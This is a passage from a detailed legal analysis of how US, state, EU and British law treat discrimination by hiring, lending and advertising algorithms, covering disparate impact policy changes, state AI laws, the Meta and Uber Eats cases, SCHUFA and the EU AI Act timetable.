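- The claimant must show, from the first complaint onwards, that the practice itself caused the gap, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The claimant must prove that an alternative would narrow the gap and serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

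Under these rules, an employer could probably defend a tool trained on its managers' decisions by showing that the tool sorts applications quickly and considers relevant experience. A model that faithfully copied the managers' prejudices would be very hard to challenge. Evidence of bias amplification would become more valuable, because it separates the disparity the model added from the disparity already in its training data.

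Under the third requirement, a claimant would lose if their fairer model was slightly less accurate or cost more to run. But the Office accepts that refusing an alternative with no drawbacks supports an inference of intent. A claimant could therefore still win if a search found an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

The Office also says that a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. An employer might therefore be liable whether it adopts the fairer model because of the racial gap or refuses it. *Ricci* partly resolves this conflict, because the Court said employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it fairly for people of every race. Comparing models before using any of them is therefore safer than replacing one after seeing whom it rejected.

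The weakest part of the opinion is its reading of the statute. Title VII requires an employer to prove "business necessity", which the Office interprets as little more than usefulness. The Office also has to explain *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. It answers that the company's history made intent likely. Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That history is suspicious, but the Court said in *Griggs* that a lack of bad intent does not excuse a practice with discriminatory effects.

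The best support for the Office's opinion is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a part of the Voting Rights Act that concerned discriminatory results to cases that strongly suggest intent. Because *Callais* involved a different statute, the Office's opinion is largely a prediction that the Court will treat Title VII the same way. The Office leaves the age discrimination law aside, so its argument does not apply to the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday*.

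### Credit, housing and consumer protection

In August 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many banks, said it would check lenders only for disparate treatment, according to regreport.info's *FDIC removes references to 'disparate impact'* (2025). In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau deleted the "effects test", its name for disparate impact, from the main federal rule on fair lending and added a statement that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise the test.

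The Federal Trade Commission followed on 7 August 2026. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* argues that the credit law forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a trait and has no wording about results. The employment and housing laws do have such wording, and the Supreme Court relied on it in accepting disparate impact claims under those laws.

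This argument is stronger than the one against Title VII, where Congress has written disparate impact into the statute, but it is still unsettled. Some trial courts have allowed impact claims under the credit law, and no appeals court has ruled on the question. Since 2024, courts have also had to interpret statutes without deferring to an agency, so neither the old credit rule nor the new one settles the question.

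The FTC also dropped a second theory, that discrimination can be an "unfair" practice under the general consumer protection law. This was a smaller loss, because a majority of commissioners first backed the theory in October 2022 and a federal court had rejected a nearly identical one from the consumer bureau. At the same time, the FTC eased some obligations in settlements involving three car-dealing defendants. The FTC might still be able to bring a case like the one against Rite Aid, because a false accusation of theft can injure a shopper of any race.

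One of the FTC's complaints is about how investigators estimate borrowers' race. When race is not recorded, they often infer it from surnames and addresses, and the FTC cites criticism that this method makes many errors for racial minorities. The objection is fair, because such errors can make a gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is, and it is also a reason to collect better records.

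The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate impact rule and leave the subject to the courts. Tenants can still bring disparate impact claims because the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them.

### The employment guidelines and the data behind them

The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. In its July 2026 agenda, it projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360 reported in October that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. Four federal agencies issued the guidelines jointly, and the EEOC says its withdrawal would not change how the others apply them.

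Employers have reasons both to welcome this and to worry about it. The guidelines are burdensome. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document if it defends a test by showing that scores predict job performance. But the guidelines also describe a method of defending a test that courts have long accepted. Ogletree Deakins points out that employers will lose this guidance but still face liability, and that courts may go on using the same principles.

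A separate proposal, which may matter more for AI, would end the federal duty to keep records showing how a selection procedure affects each race and sex. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that this duty, together with annual workforce reports, has been employers' legal basis for collecting race and sex data from applicants and staff. If an employer stopped collecting the data, claimants would lack the figures needed to calculate an impact ratio.

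In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end companies' annual reports on their workers' race, which it had required for six decades (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The reports count employees, so they could not show whom a screening tool had rejected. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg lists California, Minnesota, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York City among the places that will still collect workforce figures.

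The EEOC has also revoked its guidance on arrest and conviction records, as Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reports. A hiring model that uses arrest records can carry bias from policing into employment decisions, and employers now have less federal advice on that risk.

### What an agency cannot change

None of these steps repeals disparate impact, because neither an agency nor the president can repeal an act of Congress, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* notes. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. Private claimants can still sue under Title VII, and judges can reject the opinion. But employers will probably quote it in their defence, and Crowell & Moring expects the opinion's arguments to appear in future challenges (*DOJ Guidance Backs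 Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

Applicants mainly lose an investigator. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, but a rejected applicant usually sees them only after persuading a judge that a claim is plausible. A later administration could resume investigations, but only if employers had kept the records.

### The Montgomery County case

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about admissions to selective middle-school programmes in Montgomery County, Maryland. The admissions rules do not mention race, but a group made up largely of Asian American parents says the county rewrote them to change the racial mix of pupils and admit fewer Asian Americans. The parents allege intentional discrimination and are not challenging disparate impact law. A federal judge dismissed their claim in 2022.

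A similar dispute in Virginia shows that the outcome can depend on which comparison a court uses. After a selective high school changed its admissions rules, Asian Americans' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. They made up about 49% of applicants, so they did worse than under the old rules but were still more likely than other applicants to receive an offer. An appeals court used the second comparison and upheld the new rules, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

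If the parents in Maryland win broadly, an employer that replaces a hiring model to narrow a racial gap could also be accused of using a neutral rule for a racial purpose. Searching for less discriminatory models would look safer if the county wins.

Neither outcome would settle employment law. The parents rely on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public schools but not private employers. The Court could also rule only on which comparison to use, or on whether the parents have alleged enough for the case to continue. Even a broad ruling about officials who choose to change a racial balance would leave open whether Congress may require employers to justify unequal results.

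### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of systems used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, defined to include unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. Deployers would also have had to assess their systems for this risk. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect.

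The new law applies from 1 January 2027 and drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Deployers must instead tell people that they use an automated system, explain unfavourable decisions, let people correct wrong data and seek human review, and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce it.

Ordinary discrimination law still applies to biased tools in Colorado, but a company could meet every new duty there without comparing its selection rates for different groups. An explanation may help someone whose job history the system misread, but it will not reveal that the model gives lower scores to women in general. Human review may not help much, since reviewers in experiments largely followed a biased system's recommendations. Record-keeping could be the most useful duty if the records include scores and outcomes, because a claimant could obtain them in a lawsuit.

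### Other states and New York City

The table compares the main AI rules elsewhere.

| Place | What the rules require | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| California | Regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated tools, including for disparate impact, and make employers keep the tools' data for four years. Separate privacy regulations require notices, explanations and often an opt-out from January 2027. | Applicants and the state under the discrimination law; only the state under the privacy regulations |
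| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. They must disclose their use of AI. | Applicants, after a complaint to the state's human rights department, and the state |
| New Jersey | Rules of December 2025 set out how disparate impact claims work in employment, housing and lending, including claims about automated tools. | Individuals and the state |
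| Texas | Since January 2026, nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone does not prove intent. | Only the attorney general, who must first allow 60 days to fix the problem |
| New York City | Employers must have hiring tools independently audited every year, publish the impact ratios and notify applicants. | The city; applicants can still sue under other discrimination laws |

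If a hiring tool gave women an impact ratio of 0.70, with no sign of intent to discriminate, a rejected woman could bring a claim in California, Illinois or New Jersey, and the employer would have to justify the tool. The Texas AI law would not help her, although she could still bring a claim under Title VII. New York City's audit law would require the employer to publish the ratio but allow it to keep using the tool.

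California's privacy regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so an employer whose managers glance at a ranking may believe the regulations do not apply. The state's discrimination law also covers tools that merely assist a decision.

New York City's audits cover race and sex but not age or disability, so they would not have exposed the bias that Mobley alleges against older applicants. Enforcement of the duty to publish the audits has also been weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

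### The Earnest settlement

States can also use older laws. In July 2025 Earnest, a company that refinances student loans, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell. Her office relied partly on the state's general consumer protection law, which does not mention AI.

One of Earnest's models used the loan default rate of former students at the applicant's college, so two graduates with the same income and credit history could get different scores if their colleges had different default rates. According to the attorney general, this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. She also alleged that Earnest had trained models on arbitrary human decisions, had not tested them for disparate impact and had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status.

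Earnest could end the refusals over immigration status by deleting a rule, but it would need tests to find any bias its models had learned from human decisions. The settlement therefore required the company to set up a system for overseeing and testing its models and to report to the attorney general. No court examined the allegations, and the settlement does not show whether the models amplified any bias.

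### Attempts to override state laws

The federal government has tried to limit such state action. The April 2025 order directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact. A second order, in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome.

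The second order also led the FTC to issue a proposal in July 2026. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), it treats AI companies as deceptive if they steer a system's outputs towards undisclosed aims, including ideological ones. The law firm Steptoe notes that this could include changes made to comply with state law. The FTC gave Colorado's AI Act as an example and said federal law overrides such laws where they conflict, although Colorado had already replaced the act.

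The theory has two problems when applied to bias correction. A vendor that tells its customers how it corrected a hiring model has not hidden anything from them. And if the training data underrated some applicants, the corrected scores may be more accurate. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects more broadly that the FTC cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left in place. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt to override these laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

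Congress could override state laws, within constitutional limits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would do so temporarily, but the draft has not become law.

State employment discrimination laws have an additional defence, because Title VII expressly leaves them in force unless they require or permit something it forbids. The administration's two campaigns could combine under that exception. If courts accepted that deliberately narrowing a racial gap is itself discrimination, employers could argue that a state law requiring them to narrow one requires them to break federal law.

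## European and British law

In the European Union, three bodies of law apply to a biased hiring tool. Equality law lets a rejected applicant challenge the tool's unequal results. Data protection law limits decisions that software makes alone and entitles her to an explanation. The AI Act will require developers to look for bias before they sell such a tool, but its main duties do not begin until December 2027. Britain has its own equality and data protection laws but no equivalent of the AI Act.

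### Unequal results and the burden of proof

Direct discrimination is close to American disparate treatment, and an employer can justify it only in narrow circumstances, mainly when it is based on age. Indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact, is lawful if the employer shows that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Neither kind requires intent. *Recruiter of computer?*, a guide from the Dutch equality body (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), states that an employer is responsible even if its algorithm discriminates by accident.

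Suppose again that a retailer's tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women. In Europe, a rejected woman who can prove those figures has raised a presumption of discrimination. The retailer must then justify the tool and show that no fairer one would have met its needs, which will be difficult if it never compared equally accurate models. In the United States, if the retailer justified the tool, the woman would have to put forward a less discriminatory alternative.

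A claimant often will not have the figures she needs, because courts in many EU countries offer nothing like American discovery. Two older rulings of the EU's Court of Justice help her. In *Danfoss* (1989), women earned less on average under a pay system that they could not understand, and the Court held that the employer had to prove the system fair. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whom the employer hired, but that a refusal to give any information may count against the employer in court. Neither case involved software, but a closed scoring model resembles the Danfoss pay system because the people it affects cannot understand how it works.

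British claimants have the further advantage that they do not need to explain why their group does worse on a test. The Supreme Court held this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), where minority ethnic and older civil servants failed a promotion test more often than their colleagues and nobody could say why. The same reasoning should help an applicant whom a model rejects for reasons that even its developer cannot identify.

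EU equality law forbids race discrimination in jobs, housing and services, but it covers age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only at work. A borrower whose credit score falls because of her age must therefore rely on national law, which varies by country.

Discrimination law limits how a company can correct a biased tool. Giving men and women different cut-off scores would usually be direct discrimination, though a British employer may in some circumstances prefer a candidate from an under-represented group over an equally qualified rival. Changing the model is safer. In 2023 the dating app Breeze asked the Dutch equality body about its matching algorithm, which the company suspected of disadvantaging users with dark skin or of non-Dutch origin. The body replied that Breeze was both allowed and required to adjust the algorithm.

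### Meta's job advertisements

The burden of proof decided a Dutch case about Facebook. The campaign group Global Witness and a women's rights foundation, Bureau Clara Wichmann, complained to an equality body, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In February 2025 the institute ruled that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender in how it showed job advertisements.

MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* describes evidence from Global Witness, which placed advertisements for real jobs in several countries in 2022 and 2023. Men saw 90.9% of the advertisements for male-dominated jobs, such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of those for female-dominated jobs, such as preschool teacher.

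This evidence is scientifically weaker than the American tests that compared jobs requiring the same qualifications, because more men than women may be trained mechanics. But it was enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, and Meta then had to explain the disparity. Meta accepted that its algorithm can use data on gender and did not refute the argument that this could promote stereotyping. The algorithm learns from what people click, so showing an ad mostly to one gender can produce clicks that lead it to keep doing so. The complainants did not have to prove that this feedback loop was operating, which they could not have done without Meta's data.

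Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' lawyers, set out the rest of the Institute's reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Showing people vacancies is a service, so Meta has its own duty not to discriminate, whatever the advertisers do. Meta must also monitor the algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it, and had not shown that it did so.

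France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report back. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The Défenseur found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. It called this indirect discrimination, although the wording sounds more like direct discrimination, which Meta would have had almost no room to justify.

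Neither decision binds Meta or awards anyone money, so they are most useful as evidence in a later lawsuit. Meta would find it hard to argue that the skew is unavoidable, because it already runs software in the United States that adjusts who sees job advertisements.

### The Uber Eats claim

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, lost his work with Uber Eats on 30 April 2021, when he lost access to its app. The app regularly prompted couriers to take a selfie and compared it with their profile picture. Uber Eats told him it had found "continued mismatches". He replied that the algorithm was racist and asked for a person to look at his photographs. He then brought claims of indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation (punishing someone for complaining of discrimination).

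In the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022), Uber argued that the software was not at fault. Manjang had gone through 43 checks in under eight months. He passed all 36 that he chose to have done by computer and failed one of the seven he chose to have done by human reviewers, in December 2020, over a dark photograph that Uber later accepted was probably him. Uber said it closed the account after that failure and some unusual logins in April, and that it gave him the wrong reasons at the time.

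Manjang amended his claim to cover both possibilities. He argued that if people had rejected his photograph, that could also be indirect discrimination, because people are worse at recognising faces of other races. He also alleged that Uber checked Black couriers more often than white ones. Uber asked the tribunal to throw the case out, but Judge Frazer refused, because Uber's log of the checks was only "one piece of the puzzle" and nobody could judge the claims fairly until the company disclosed what had happened.

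The parties settled in March 2024, before a 17-day hearing due that November. According to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, Britain's equality body and a drivers' union had paid for the case, and Uber Eats never fully explained to Manjang why it had restored his account. *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024) attributes the suspension to biased software. No tribunal made that finding, and if Uber's log is complete, the software recognised him every time. The case is better evidence of how much claimants need disclosure than of biased software. Manjang sued over an algorithm because Uber's own messages pointed to one, and he learned of the company's other explanation only from its defence.

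### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

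Credit agencies used to argue that the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions did not apply to them because lenders made the decisions. The EU Court of Justice rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency described its method in broad terms and withheld the details as a trade secret.

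The Court of Justice of the European Union held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Under any other reading, the woman who had been refused a loan could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, since SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank did not know how the score worked. The ruling also requires national laws that authorise such scoring to include safeguards against discriminatory effects.

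The judgment resembles the ruling that Workday could be liable as its customers' legal agent, and it probably applies to vendors of hiring scores too. It has a similar weak point, because a vendor can say that its customers treat the score as one factor among several, and a court would then have to find out how recruiters actually use it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court set out what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her data the credit agency had used and how. A formula alone would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information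 to a court or regulator, which then decides what the person may see.

Such an explanation can give an applicant something to investigate, but it does not prove that her whole group is disadvantaged. If she learns that a different postcode would have raised her score, she can then ask whether postcode is a proxy for membership of that group.

### Britain's new rule on automated decisions

Britain inherited the EU rule but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes to automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Most of these decisions no longer have to fit one of the three exceptions, but organisations must still tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. These rules do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The ICO says a manager's glance at a red rating does not count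 as meaningful involvement.

Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. A British employer can therefore let software reject applicants based on their CVs, but generally not based on their recorded ethnicity. The restriction does little to reduce learned bias, because CVs contain proxies for ethnicity. The Equality Act 2010 still applies to the software's decisions.

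The EU may also loosen its rule. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that a broader package of changes to data law was still going through the legislature in July 2026.

### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include tools that screen job applicants, target job advertisements, score borrowers or decide who gets public benefits. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that software for detecting financial fraud is exempt from the credit category.

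Developers must use training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, examine it for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct those biases. The duty to examine the data is the important one for historical bias, because a file of prejudiced hiring decisions can be both relevant and representative.

Article 15 explicitly addresses feedback loops. If a system continues to learn after its release, the developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. It is unclear whether this covers a model that its vendor retrains each year and releases as a new version, or an agent that changes only its memory. The duty to examine data for bias is broader. It applies "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", whether or not the system keeps learning. Software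 that forecasts crime by district, the subject of the best-known theoretical work on loops, appears to fall outside both duties because the Act's list of police uses concerns assessments of individuals.

The employer or lender that uses a high-risk system has duties as well:

- It must give oversight to trained people who can override the system and who know that reviewers tend to defer to machines. In experiments, reviewers followed biased recommendations anyway.
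- It must use suitable input data, monitor the system and tell people that it is using it on them.
- It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. That is too short to reveal a loop that builds up over years.
- Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Most private employers need not, although the GDPR will usually require them to carry out a data protection assessment.

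A person who suffers a significant decision based on such a system can also ask the user to explain the system's role in it.

### The amended timetable

Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late.

| Date | What applies |
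|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on some uses, such as inferring race from biometric data or predicting crimes from a person's profile alone |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
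| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Until December 2027, developers have no duty under the AI Act to test hiring tools for bias, so applicants cannot count on records of such tests. The delay does not make a biased tool lawful, because equality law and the GDPR still apply.

The treatment of older systems may matter more than the delay. If a vendor releases a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. This gives vendors a reason to release tools early and avoid redesigning them. The amendment does not settle whether retraining on new data counts as a design change. If retraining does not count, a vendor could retrain a tool on the tool's own biased decisions year after year without coming under the rules meant to prevent this.

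The Act also helps equality bodies investigate closed models. They can ask the authority that supervises the AI market for the documents that developers must produce, and the authority must obtain them from the developer or user if necessary. An equality body could then use the developer's own bias tests to support an applicant's claim, though this will be of limited use until the documents exist.

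### Using sensitive data to find bias

Testing for racial bias requires data on race, but the GDPR generally forbids processing data on race, ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation. The original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, extends this exception to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI. An employer can now use the exception to test a hiring tool it has bought.

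The processing must be "strictly necessary", a limit that the EU's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep, according to the National Law Review. A company must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and record why. It must also restrict access, use safeguards such as replacing names with codes, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so a company can test for bias by sex or age without meeting these conditions.

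Two of the conditions could hinder good testing. No other party may receive or access the data, so an employer that holds data on its applicants' ethnicity apparently cannot pass it to the vendor that holds the model, and they would have to run the test on the employer's side. A company must also delete the data after it corrects the bias, which will make it harder to notice if the bias comes back, as it did within months in Amsterdam. To test again, the company would have to collect the data again and justify doing so.

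The wider permission does not require anyone to look for bias. A cautious employer may decide that it is safer to collect no data, because it can break data protection law by testing badly but will not be fined under Article 4a for not testing.

### Fines and compensation

Under the AI Act, a company that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. The limits are €35 million or 7% for banned uses, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving false information to the authorities. Smaller companies generally face the lower of the two figures. GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4%. The Dutch tax authority paid GDPR fines for its use of nationality in the childcare benefits scandal, but fines under either law do not go to the people harmed.

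Equality law is claimants' best route to compensation. British tribunals can award lost earnings and a sum for injury to feelings, with no upper limit. If indirect discrimination was unintentional, they must consider other remedies first. EU countries set their own rules, but the penalties must deter discrimination. Germany limits the award for emotional harm to three months' pay for applicants who would not have got the job even without discrimination, a group that would include most applicants in a case about a screening tool.

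The GDPR gives people a right to compensation, including for distress, and both the vendor of an AI system and the company using it can be liable. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a claimant must prove that a breach of the GDPR harmed her, but that the harm does not have to be serious. She may find it easier to prove that a company failed to explain a decision than that it discriminated, but the award is likely to be small unless she can link the missing explanation to a lost job or loan.

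The AI Act creates no right to compensation. A person can complain to the authorities, and might use a developer's failure to test for bias as evidence in an equality claim. The European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, and its preamble states that discrimination does not by itself trigger liability. A job applicant rejected by a biased model therefore has no claim under it for the rejection alone. A patient with dark skin might have a claim if software trained mostly on images of pale skin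 missed her cancer and the delay in treatment injured her.
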